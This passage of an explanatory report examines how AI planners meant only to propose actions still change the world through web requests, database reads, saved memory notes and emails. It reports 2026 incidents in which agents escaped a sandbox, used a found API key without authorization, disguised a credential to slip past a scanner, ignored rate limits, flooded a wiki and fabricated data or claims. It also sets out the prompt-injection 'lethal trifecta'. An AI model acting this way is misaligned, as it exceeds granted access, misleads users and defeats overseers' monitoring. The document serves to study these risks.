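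The objection gives some reason not to treat every search as harmful. For a leaked query to harm the hospital group in this way, someone with an interest has to receive it, work out what it means and act on it. Gurung and colleagues measured only the second step, and assumed a reader who sees everything. Suppose, for illustration, that an interested reader notices 1% of research tasks, infers something useful from 34% of those, and acts on half of those inferences. About one task in 600 then leads to a reaction. A single manager could reasonably accept that risk, but a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a year should expect about 17 reactions, including some to plans that its managers rejected.

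## When reading a page, an API or a database changes something

A planner's requests can also change the computers that process them. A request that appears only to read data may delete a page, charge an account or reserve the last item in stock. The web's designers anticipated part of this problem in the 1990s, and developers still use their distinction between safe and unsafe requests.

### What the web's standard means by "safe"

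Browsers and web servers communicate using a protocol called HTTP. Each HTTP request starts with a method, a word for the kind of operation the sender wants. The sender uses GET to request a page or other data, POST to submit data for the server to process, such as a completed order form, and DELETE to ask the server to remove something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) sets out the current rules, which engineers usually cite by their document number, RFC 9110.

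A safe request uses a method that is "essentially read-only". The client, the program that sends the request, neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method is also not expected to cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server. GET and three less common methods are safe, but POST and DELETE are not.

The definition expressly allows side effects. Most servers write every request to a log, and Fielding counts this as safe even though the log might fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking on an advertisement can also be a safe request, although the advertiser often pays for the click. If the planner reaches the clinic chain's website through a sponsored search result, the chain may pay for the visit. In Fielding's account, the client didn't ask for such effects and can't be held accountable for them.

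Whoever runs the website is partly responsible. For instance, editing software sometimes puts a command in a page's address, as in "page?do=delete". GET counts as a safe method, but using it to fetch that address may delete the page. Fielding requires the owner to disable the command when the request uses a safe method, and warns of "unfortunate side effects" for owners who don't.

In HTTP, "safe" describes what the client asks for and does not guarantee what the server will do. A server may respond to a GET request by running a program, and the client does not need to be told. Rose (2017), in a message to the group that maintains HTTP, suggested that this is why the standard leaves the judgment to the client alone. The HTTP/1.0 text in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *12.2 Safe Methods* calls the rule a "convention".

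The convention lets search engines visit billions of pages without asking each owner which links are dangerous, and it lets browsers load a page before the user needs it. But it settles who is to blame for a side effect, while a propose-only planner's promise is about whether the effect happens. Suppose the data vendor in the clinic example accepts credit checks by GET. Under the standard, the hospital group asked only to read something, but if the check leaves a mark on the chain's file, the call has had an external effect.

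The HTTP method can also make a harmless call look risky. Many sites accept long or complicated searches by POST, so a rule that allowed only safe methods would block those searches too. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new safe method for such searches. QUERY carries the search in the body of the request instead of the address, which helps privacy a little because addresses are more likely to be logged.

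Even a QUERY request may lead the server to create a new page for the query or its results, with its own address. The shopping sites did roughly this with the searches of Anthropic's agents. Reschke and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive parts of a query out of such an address. A planner can't tell in advance whether a site does this.

### Links that did something when software opened them

In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked. Within days, users of Backpack, an online organiser, reported that their pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on Signal v. Noise by Backpack's makers, blamed the program, which fetched links marked "delete this" along with the rest and bypassed the "Are you sure?" prompts that websites ran in the browser. One reader commented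 that the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Another couldn't use webmail because the program kept opening the sign-out link.

Advance fetching may not explain every lost page. Several readers tested the accelerator and got conflicting results. One found that it fetched a link after the mouse had rested on it for about half a second, while another saw no damage to admin pages that had delete links. A third suspected that Google was showing people stored copies of other users' pages, so a stranger might have clicked "delete". Hicks (2005) gave this some support in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reporting that early users were receiving pages under other people's logins. Still, the makers of Backpack blocked advance fetching after investigating their own case, which is decent evidence that it caused at least some of the deletions.

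The readers also argued about who was at fault. Many said the websites were broken because a delete link should never work by GET. David Heinemeier Hansson replied that the wording of the standard at the time, that GET "should not" do such things, left room for exceptions. Developers had thought a login page justified an exception because automated programs had never gone past one.

Hansson's point about logins matters for planners whichever side was right. Search engines had followed links on public pages for years, but delete links were mostly on pages that only a signed-in user could open. The accelerator ran inside the signed-in user's browser, so it could reach those links. A planner with access to a manager's accounts can reach them too. It may be safer to let a planner read a stranger's website than the company's own project tracker, where nearly every page has buttons that change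 something.

A similar accident happened with email. A mailing list can include a web address in the hidden header of each message for people who want to leave the list. Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, explain that anti-spam software often fetched every address in the header. The sender's server couldn't distinguish these requests from a person's, so it unsubscribed people who had never asked to leave.

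Senders responded by showing a confirmation page with a button that a scanner would not press. But the extra step annoyed readers, and some reported the mail as junk instead. Under Levine and Herkula's fix, fetching the address with GET can still bring up the confirmation page, but a POST to the same address, containing a fixed phrase, unsubscribes the reader at once. Mail software must not send the POST without the reader's consent.

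This restores the convention but works only if scanners follow it, because a scanner that sent POST requests freely could still unsubscribe people. Senders can also still detect some email reading. Levine and Herkula mention that a sender can embed an image in a message and see whether the recipient's software fetches it, which confirms that the address is in use. If the planner opens an old message from the broker and loads its images, the broker could learn that someone at the hospital is reading it again.

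### Lookups that cost money, leave marks or reserve stock

Many APIs charge for each request. Suppose a data vendor charges $2 for a report on a company, and the planner orders 300 reports to compare the clinic chain with its competitors. The hospital group owes $600 even if the manager rejects the plan. A spending limit handles this fairly well, because the planner's own user pays and the vendor states the price in advance.

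A credit check can affect the person or company being checked. In the United States, credit bureaus distinguish between soft inquiries, which don't affect a consumer's score, and hard inquiries, which usually follow an application for credit and can lower the score by a few points. Other lenders can see hard inquiries. Practice varies more for companies, so the check on the clinic chain might leave no trace or might show the chain's bank that someone made an inquiry. If the vendor offers both kinds of check through one API, a single setting in the planner's request could determine which kind it runs.

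Some sellers reserve stock when they quote a price. Ticket sites commonly hold seats for several minutes while a buyer looks at the total. A supplier with 20 ultrasound machines might likewise reserve the quoted number for half an hour. A planner could sensibly ask for quotes on 2, 5 and 10 machines to find out about volume discounts, but together those requests would reserve 17 machines, and another clinic that needs four would find only three available.

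Reading a mailbox can change it. IMAP, a standard protocol for fetching email from a server, has one command that retrieves a message's text and marks it as read, and another that retrieves the text without marking it. If the planner's mail tool uses the first command, the manager may overlook a message that no person has opened. The protocol's designers anticipated this problem and provided the second command, but the tool's developer has to choose it.

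### What a database query can change

Most business databases use a language called SQL, in which SELECT reads data, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change it. Restricting a planner to SELECT statements does not fully prevent changes, because a SELECT statement can call a stored function, a small program kept inside the database that can change data. A query such as "SELECT close_account(4817)" would be allowed and could close the account. Asking for the next invoice number can also use that number up, leaving a gap in the records.

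Having the database itself refuse changes works better. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator can make a session read-only, which blocks ordinary writes, even those made inside a function. With additional software installed, some functions can also contact other computers or send email, and the read-only setting does not reliably stop them. The administrator can prevent most of this by also limiting which functions the planner may call.

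Reading can also make other people wait. Databases use locks to keep users from interfering with each other, and in some systems nobody can change a record until others have finished reading it. A planner that counts patients across several years of appointments might delay the reception staff. Some applications add their own locks. One developer who commented on Signal v. Noise had built systems that locked a record whenever a user opened it to edit it. He worried that the accelerator would lock everything for the first person who signed in.

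Many databases also keep an audit trail, which records who looked at what. When the planner counts the patients who live near the clinics, the hospital may well log the access. This log entry is an external effect by the definition used here, but the hospital wants it because it helps reveal misuse of patient records. A sensible boundary therefore has to consider whether the people responsible for a system want a change, not just whether one occurs.

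### Labels for tools

A planner usually chooses a tool by name, and the developer has already decided how the tool works, including which HTTP method or database setting it uses. Since March 2025, MCP, the connector standard described earlier, has let developers attach four labels to a tool for the client software that runs the planner. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) reviewed these labels in a March 2026 post.

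| Label | What it indicates | Assumed if missing | How client software might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | No | Skip the confirmation |
| Destructive | The tool's changes may destroy something, instead of only adding to it | Yes | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes | Treat what comes back with suspicion |

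The specification calls all of these labels hints, because the client software relies on the tool developer to make them accurate. A tool labeled read-only could still delete the user's files. When the labels were first under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered what a client could do with a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, thought clients should ignore labels from untrusted sources. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to distrust the labels unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

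In practice the labels protect less than the cautious defaults suggest. Many tools have no labels, and client programs vary in how strictly they treat unlabeled tools as risky. The maintainers wrote in March that most clients treat a tool as trusted once a user has installed it, and that none displayed the labels when asking for approval. For anything that needs a guarantee, they recommend network controls or sandboxing, which restricts what a running program can reach.

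Accurate labels can mislead too. A developer can fairly call a search tool read-only, even though searches reveal information to outsiders. The vendor of a credit check might also honestly call its tool read-only if it counts only its own database as the "environment" and forgets the credit file that the chain's bank can see.

A label also covers the whole tool, although the effect may depend on the request. Neither "read-only" nor its opposite describes a tool well if it performs both soft and hard credit checks, or if it runs any database query the planner writes. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project is considering labels that could change from call to call. Under its charter, the group can make recommendations but can't change the specification.

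The maintainers are more hopeful about using labels to catch risky combinations. They cite programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", meaning access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way of communicating with outsiders. An agent with all three can read hostile instructions on a web page and obey them by sending private data away. One possible rule would block open-world tools once an agent has read something private. Under this rule, the planner in the clinic example could not email the broker after reading the hospital's database. But the search, the website visit and the credit check would already have happened, and the planner would have to do all its outside research before looking at the hospital's figures.

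### The wiki incident of 2026

Under MCP's definitions, posting a message is an addition, so a developer could accurately label a posting tool non-destructive. Someone may still have to clean up what it posts. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents run by OpenAI began writing on it on 24 May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers later found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts there, and about 18,000 across all the sites they had identified. The agents were working on timed tests that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers with one another.

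A moderator noticed the activity in June and started deleting the posts, but the agents put up new pages in response. If removing a post took ten seconds, clearing 17,000 would take about 47 hours, though wiki software often lets a moderator delete a whole page at once. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site. Those dates cover about a month, but *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes roughly two months of use and more than 15,000 edits.

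OpenAI acknowledged the incident in September, after Reuters had reported it. The company said it had not disclosed the incident publicly because it had treated such behaviour mainly as a research question. It had changed its view because "we've started to see misalignment cause new types of real-world impact". OpenAI uses "misalignment" to mean models acting against their developers' intentions. It promised a framework for reporting similar cases and was still notifying others whom its models had affected less significantly. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from the company.

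The agents wrote these posts on purpose, to communicate, whereas the changes caused by delete links were accidents. OpenAI was also testing the agents, not selling them as planners that only propose actions. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary reading changes a website by mistake. It does show that an agent doing research on the open web can reach pages that anyone may edit, and that one company's agents can post far more on such a page than its human visitors ever did.

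Other sites may have received similar posts. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported on 10 September that volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation. In most cases the volunteers couldn't tell which company's agents had written the messages, so the site's owner wouldn't know which company to complain to.

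## Saving notes and asking people questions

The agents that took over the German wiki were using it as a shared notebook. Most planners can instead save notes in a store that the developer provides, where they don't create pages that a moderator has to delete. A saved note has its effect later, when software passes the note to a planner working on a different task. A question to a person has an effect sooner, because the person learns something by reading it.

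### From one note to another manager's budget

A language model retains nothing between calls. For a planner to use something it found last month, software has to save text and put it back into the model's input. Suppose the broker in the clinic example replies that the owners might listen to offers around $12 million. If the planner saves this as "Owners will sell, about $12 million", the note leaves out the broker's doubt.

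The software stores the note with a date and usually a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that it can find related notes later. The developer's setup of the store determines who can read the note. The store may belong to one manager's account, to a project, or to every planner the hospital group runs, and system administrators can usually read everything in it. The model may not receive any of this information when it writes the note.

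A month later, a second manager asks for a five-year budget for outpatient care. The software compares this request with the stored notes and adds the few most similar to the model's input. The model reads the note and the request as parts of one text, and the new budget sets aside $12 million for clinics. The second manager never saw the broker's email. The first manager rejected the plan that the note was for, but rejecting a plan doesn't normally delete the notes made for it.

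### Whether a saved note is internal

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, proposed a framework called CoALA, which supplies much of the vocabulary for agent memory. It divides an agent's actions into external and internal ones. External actions deal with the world outside the agent, for example by controlling a robot, visiting a website, calling an API or talking to a person. Internal actions deal with the agent's own memory, and there are three kinds:

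- Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory, which holds what the agent is using at the moment.
- Reasoning uses the language model to produce new content in working memory.
- Learning writes to long-term memory, which can hold past experiences, facts, and procedures such as the agent's own code.

CoALA's line between external and internal would make a poor action boundary. Asking the manager whether the clinics must keep their staff is an external action, because CoALA puts requests for clarification under dialogue with people. Saving a price that a stranger will rely on is internal. A planner that needed permission for external actions only would have to ask before asking, but could save whatever it liked. (This is no criticism of Sumers and colleagues, who wanted to describe agents, not to regulate them.)

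CoALA's decision cycle fits the problem better. In each cycle, an agent first uses retrieval and reasoning to consider what to do, then selects and executes one action, which is either external or a form of learning, such as writing to memory. A memory write therefore counts as something the agent does, like sending an email, rather than as part of the thinking that came before. Sumers and colleagues also consider changes to an agent's procedures much riskier than writing new facts or experiences, because such changes can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

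Whether a note is internal also depends on what counts as the agent. If the planner deletes the note when the task ends, no later task can use it, and it is about as internal as the model's reasoning. If the note survives until the same manager's next task, its effects at least fall on the person the planner works for. If several planners share the store, the note works as a message from one planner to another. CoALA classes dialogue with other agents as external, so a sentence would be external if the planner sent it to another planner but internal if the planner saved it where the other would read it.

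Agents don't always keep track of whose memories are whose, either. In AI Village, a public project, agents built on several companies' models work together on open-ended goals for weeks at a time. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of one day there, explains that these agents know their own past only from the text in front of them and from separate memory files. It also reports that the project's various Claude models seem bad at telling one another apart, and that one of them posted an introduction that appears to copy another's.

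Removing the memory tool may not stop this kind of message. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents can store goals for a later agent to pursue, even one built on a different model. When the dedicated memory interface was off, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

### What wrong notes do to later tasks

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, gave three agents between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks each and varied what the agents saved as they worked. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified types of attack on a computer network. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and received the one to four most similar records from its memory with each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

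| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that matched the known right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a tendency they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, including its mistakes. The agent may then save its own flawed output, which becomes an example for the next task. To check this explanation, they reran the driving tasks, storing correct paths instead of the agent's own. The agent performed better from the start, and when it saved everything, the improvement grew as the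 run went on.

Agents did best when they saved only correct work, but that requires a reviewer who knows the right answer. The experiment simulated a human reviewer by comparing the work with a known answer, which doesn't exist for a question like the price of a clinic chain. The realistic substitute is a second language model that judges what to keep. This helped the health-records agent a great deal, but the driving agent did worse than when it saved nothing. Deleting old records that the second model rated as unhelpful also cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The same procedure raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the ratings came from comparison with the known answers.

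These figures mix the effects of thousands of good and bad records. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single error. They chose questions that a memory system had answered correctly about long conversations of text and images. A language model then replaced the relevant fact in the system's records with a plausible wrong one, and the system went on saving and merging records until the conversation ended. In a control run, the edit only reordered the sentences.

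They planted 133 wrong values in this way, and 80% were still in memory at the end of the conversation. The system answered 45% of the affected questions wrongly, compared with 2% in the control runs, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the bad record as evidence. So a manager who asked the planner where the $12 million came from would probably get a real note containing the figure. Instructing the model to check its own answers didn't help much. Without a hint that something was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases.

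The planted errors raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points when another record or image still supported the right answer, and by 68 points when nothing else did. The broker's price probably belongs in the second group, because the planner heard it from one person. However, the 45% rate applies only to questions that depend on the altered fact, which most later tasks would never use. Jiang and colleagues also used the same model as the memory system, the writer of the errors and the judge.

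Some of an error's effect wears off as the conversation continues. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an assistant make one false statement in the third turn of a 15-turn conversation with a simulated user. They ran four versions of each conversation, in which the error could reach the assistant's memory, the user's next question, both, or neither. When the error could reach both, it appeared in the assistant's next ordinary reply 58 percentage points more often than when it could reach neither for one model, and 64 points more often for the other. Twelve turns later, the differences were 4 and 7 points.

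An error can drop out of ordinary replies just because the conversation has moved on. The assistant repeated the false fact for longer when asked about it directly, so the decline in ordinary replies overstates how much it had forgotten. The error faded steadily when the system continually rewrote its memory as one summary, but stayed when the system kept each exchange as a separate entry.

Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing the damage three turns after the error. Restoring the conversation to what it would have been without the error, while leaving the bad memory in place, removed 27.5% of the remaining effect. Restoring only the memory removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. For the hospital group, this suggests that telling the planner "that price was only a rumour" may do little for later tasks unless the note is corrected too. The experiment used small models with 7 billion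 parameters and counted only conversations in which the error had entered memory, so larger models in ordinary use might do better.

Deleting the note may not be enough either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle it calls error reproduction. An agent draws a mistaken rule from experience and follows it, and the software records what the agent did. Later the agent draws new rules from those records. Deleting the original rule leaves the records in place, so the agent can derive the rule again. In the hospital's case, a manager might delete the note about $12 million but leave three budgets based on it in the planner's store.

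The evidence for the full cycle is thin. Wang and colleagues traced which rules had influenced later ones. In most of six settings, rules descended from harmful-looking ones looked harmful more often. They had no group sizes for this comparison and don't claim that it establishes a cause. A more direct test compared agents that stored the rules they drew from experience with agents that used each rule once and discarded it. Discarding rules gave better results in all four settings. The largest difference was on simulated household chores with the model Llama-4-Scout, which succeeded on 54.7% of new tasks when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them. In the other three settings, the gain was between 3 and 12 percentage points.

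Notes can also be very useful. In another test, Wang and colleagues had an agent attempt 30 tasks involving everyday apps. It succeeded on 23% of them without instructions, 40% with correct prepared instructions and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct instructions therefore gained about five tasks, while incorrect ones lost about one. Banning notes that outlast a task would prevent such errors, but it would also give up this kind of benefit on every task.

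These experiments measured whether an agent got things right, not whether it harmed other people. But they show that a saved note can change what the same model does on a later task, sometimes by a lot. Such a change breaks the propose-only promise if the first plan was rejected and the later task belongs to somebody else.

### Why asking counts as acting

The clinic planner's email, like its searches, can reveal the hospital group's interest, but the email goes directly to someone whose business is selling clinics.

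An email can also give people new ideas. If the planner writes "Would the owners consider selling before the end of the year?", the broker hears of a possible deal and a deadline that may not have existed before. The owners may start to think about retiring. This can happen even if the planner says nothing false and isn't trying to persuade anyone.

Asking questions also takes up the recipients' time. If the planner emails a question to 40 brokers and each spends six minutes on it, that adds up to four hours of work by people who don't work for the hospital group, while sending the emails takes the planner almost no effort. Even working out who is writing can take effort. *my bot pen pal* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a newsletter writer who began to get replies within seconds of sending. The writer looked up the address, found that it belonged to an AI assistant service, and wondered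 why anyone had set it up and what to do about it.

The main US regulation on research with people, 45 CFR 46, offers a precedent for treating questions as actions. Under its definition, a person becomes a human subject when a researcher obtains information about them through "intervention or interaction" and then uses it. Interaction includes communication, so emailing people a questionnaire counts, even though nothing physically happens to them. The regulation is less strict when a researcher contacts nobody and only studies existing records, applying only if the information is private and identifiable.

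The regulation covers surveys and interviews but exempts many of them, for instance when nobody could readily identify the participants from the recorded answers, or when disclosing the answers couldn't reasonably damage the participants' finances, reputation or legal position. A designer could copy this structure for planners by requiring a check whenever a planner contacts a person, and letting low-risk questions through.

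The clinic email would fall outside the regulation for at least two reasons. The regulation covers studies meant to produce general knowledge, and a hospital's purchasing plan isn't one. It also protects people about whom the researcher learns something, while the planner is asking the broker about the owners. The owners stand to gain or lose from the answer, but the planner never contacts them. The precedent supports the idea that asking a question is an action, but a rule for planners would also have to cover the people the question concerns.

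### What agents sent when they could email strangers

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Shoshannah Tekofsky, AI Village, 2025) describes the best-documented case, two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors. The agents had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person.

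To reduce global poverty, one of their goals, the agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they were promoting it to charities. Only Heifer International answered. Two of its representatives, writing separately to two of the agents, turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew in later emails until, according to Claude Opus 4.1, Heifer was "deploying globally".

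Opus 4.1 had received one of the rejections itself. Its notes, which the software included in every prompt, contained both its own record of the rejection and Sonnet's claim of validation, but the emails were based on the claim. Having the correct record in memory didn't prevent the error here, in contrast to the finding that a second record protects against a planted error. The results may differ because a model writing promotional emails has a reason to prefer the flattering version, which it doesn't have when answering a quiz question.

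GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar made-up claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones, and o3 sent none. These numbers are too small to tell us much about how the models differ. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the project as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment.

These emails were also promotional, and a planner asking a question has less reason to exaggerate. It might still exaggerate to get an answer, for example by claiming that the hospital group has already spoken to other sellers. The number of emails is more relevant than the exaggeration in them. Four agents with an email account and a broad goal tried to send about 20 messages a day, but most failed because the agents had invented the addresses. More capable agents would presumably get more of the addresses right.

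A later case from the same project gives some support to this. On 25 December 2025, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 was preparing an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, a programmer who co-created the Go language. Willison, who published part of the agent's log, points out that it used a trick for finding a programmer's email address, which is to add ".patch" to the web address of a change they have made on the code-sharing site GitHub. Fetching that page looked harmless, but its only purpose was to let the agent send the email. The people who run AI Village have told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, but their update doesn't give the date of that instruction, so it's unclear whether the agent already had it.

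Taking a message back is harder than sending it. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies of AI agents, describes an agent that tried to protect confidential information in an email but had no tool for deleting messages. It disabled its entire email program instead, without properly checking that the information was gone. Even with a delete tool, the agent could have removed the email only from its own mailbox.

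### Questions to the person who wants the plan

The planner's question to the manager about whether the clinics must keep their present staff should be treated separately. The manager asked for the plan and expects to be consulted. More importantly, nobody else knows what the manager wants. Requiring permission for such questions would also be absurd in practice, because the planner would have to ask a question to get it.

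Still, a question can steer the person who answers it. Suppose 60% of managers in this position would, on reflection, prefer to cut staff costs and 40% would prefer to keep everyone. A plan that suits the manager is worth 10 and one that doesn't is worth 2. If the planner doesn't ask, it should propose the cuts, for an average value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If it asks a neutral question, it always chooses the right plan and gets 10, so asking adds 3.2.

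Now suppose the planner asks "Must the clinics keep their present staff?" without mentioning the cost, and one in five of the managers who would have preferred cuts says yes because no is an uncomfortable answer. The share of plans that keep everyone rises from 40% to 52%. The average value is 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × 2 = 9.04, so asking is still worth 2.24. The leading question looks useful to managers by this measure, but it has changed the decision in about one case in eight. A designer who checks only whether clarifying questions improve the plans would probably miss this effect.

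The planner's choice of questions also affects the plan. If it has eight open questions and the manager has patience for two, it has to assume answers to the other six. Asking about staff makes the manager think about staff, and the lease on the largest clinic may never come up. Asking nothing would affect the plan too, because the planner would then assume all eight answers. The manager can see the two questions and object to them, but may not notice the assumptions in a long plan.

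"Querying the AGI user", an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes this as a general difficulty for any design in which an advanced AI checks things with a person. The designer has to decide which matters deserve the person's attention and keep the AI from manipulating the answers. Manipulation becomes a more serious problem if training rewards the planner when users approve its plans, because the planner could then gain by asking questions whose answers commit the user to a plan it can easily write. It is unknown whether current products do this. How the finished plan itself influences the user is a matter for the approval gate.

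The closest measurements concern assumptions that enter a conversation unnoticed. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the false statement could spread through the user's next question alone, even when it was kept out of memory. This route was generally weaker than memory, but mistakes about a user's plans spread through it more readily than most other kinds. A language model simulated the users, and a real manager might well have noticed the mistake, or might have trusted it more.

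Questions and notes can also reinforce each other. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes agents whose replies assume some personal attribute of the user, which prompts answers that strengthen the stored profile. A planner with the note "this manager puts cost first" might ask "How much should the plan save on staff?" The manager names a figure because the planner asked for one, and the planner records it as further evidence that the manager puts cost first.

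## What happens when the information is hard to get

Suppose the data vendor refuses the clinic planner's request for a credit check because the hospital group has no account. The planner could write "debts unknown" in the plan or look for another way to get the figures. During 2026, agents run by more than one company faced this kind of choice, mostly in training or testing. Some sent thousands more requests, ignored limits on the sites they were reading, or used login details they had found online. In most of the cases below, the agents were only trying to answer an ordinary research question.

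### Why an agent keeps trying

Training often rewards a research agent for its final answer, as described earlier. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and an honest "I couldn't find it" scores a. An agent that has failed so far can try another route, which works with probability p and costs c in score. If that route fails too, the agent can still admit failure afterwards. Another attempt therefore raises its expected score whenever

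p(1 − a) > c

If failure scores zero and attempts carry no penalty, any chance of success is worth taking. Giving credit for honesty helps less than one might expect. With an honesty credit of a = 0.3 and a 5% chance of success, one more attempt still gains 0.035 on average. To make the agent stop, the developer has to penalize the attempt itself.

Credit for honesty is more useful against invented answers. A made-up figure that fools the grader 20% of the time scores 0.2 on average, less than the 0.3 for admitting failure. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a case of both problems. A user asked an OpenAI model a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model searched for API keys (passwords that programs use), found one exposed online and used it without authorization. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made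 them up and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for.

In another case, the user wanted the names of lakes above a certain size, and the model worked them out correctly with a short program. But the instructions called for a citation to a web page, so without asking the user, the model uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

An agent's chance of getting past a restriction depends on how long it keeps trying as well as how clever it is. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, an agent will get past the restriction about 10% of the time if it quits after 10 attempts and about 95% of the time if it makes up to 300.

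OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction. A newer model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways out of its sandbox.

In one internal test, the newer model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published its result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

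OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody seems to have been harmed, and the contest arguably benefited. Still, closing the post did not reverse the model's effect on what people outside the company knew.

OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, although training them specifically to remember helped. If a user tells a planner at the start to stay off a certain site, the planner may therefore be more likely to visit it several hours later. Checking each step separately can also fail. When a scanner blocked one model from using a login credential, the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to look at where a whole sequence of steps is leading.

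This behaviour seems to be concentrated on hard questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. Of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board, 93% came from the hardest 22%, so a hard task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Security tests differ from research questions, so this ratio probably won't apply to research questions. But a developer who tests a planner only on questions with easily available answers could well miss the problem.

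### From repeated requests to access nobody granted

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found many of the 2026 cases by searching the public records of a website that scans web pages for threats. Agents had been using the scanner to open pages for them. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) describes an agent that tried on 6 March to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It first requested the data directly. When that failed, it went through one outside service and then another, and its last attempt was much more elaborate than its first.

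The same records contain simpler lookups from November 2025 and attempts to break into websites in May and June 2026. The agents may have learned to escalate over successive training runs. Cable and colleagues consider their evidence consistent with this explanation but not proof of it, and they are less confident that the November activity came from the same agents.

In the mildest case that OpenAI has acknowledged, its agents copied public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They apparently did so as part of ordinary research. According to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC data. Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government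 websites* reports that OpenAI still judged some of the agents' behaviour inappropriate. The attribution is firm because OpenAI itself confirmed the activity, but the number of requests is unclear.

Agents looking for UN trade and development figures ignored a clearer signal to stop. *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that engineer Rowan Howard-Jones counted more than 16,000 scans of a UN statistics service between 13 April and 19 June. All of the data was public. The service rejected 82 requests for exceeding its rate limit, a cap on how often a visitor may send requests, but the agents kept sending them and found ways around other blocks. Howard-Jones compared this to someone who "won't take 'no' for an answer", but didn't call it hacking.

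Howard-Jones thinks OpenAI very likely ran these agents. Some of the pages they built had labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", which is weak evidence because anyone could write that. Better evidence comes from a small public wiki, where Howard-Jones found 54 network addresses connected with the same UN research. Of these, 45 had also edited the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

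On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights statistics about schools. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) matches the requests to a question in a public test of web research. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counselors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying. The agents also tried a crude attack to bypass the site's normal filters, but it failed. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

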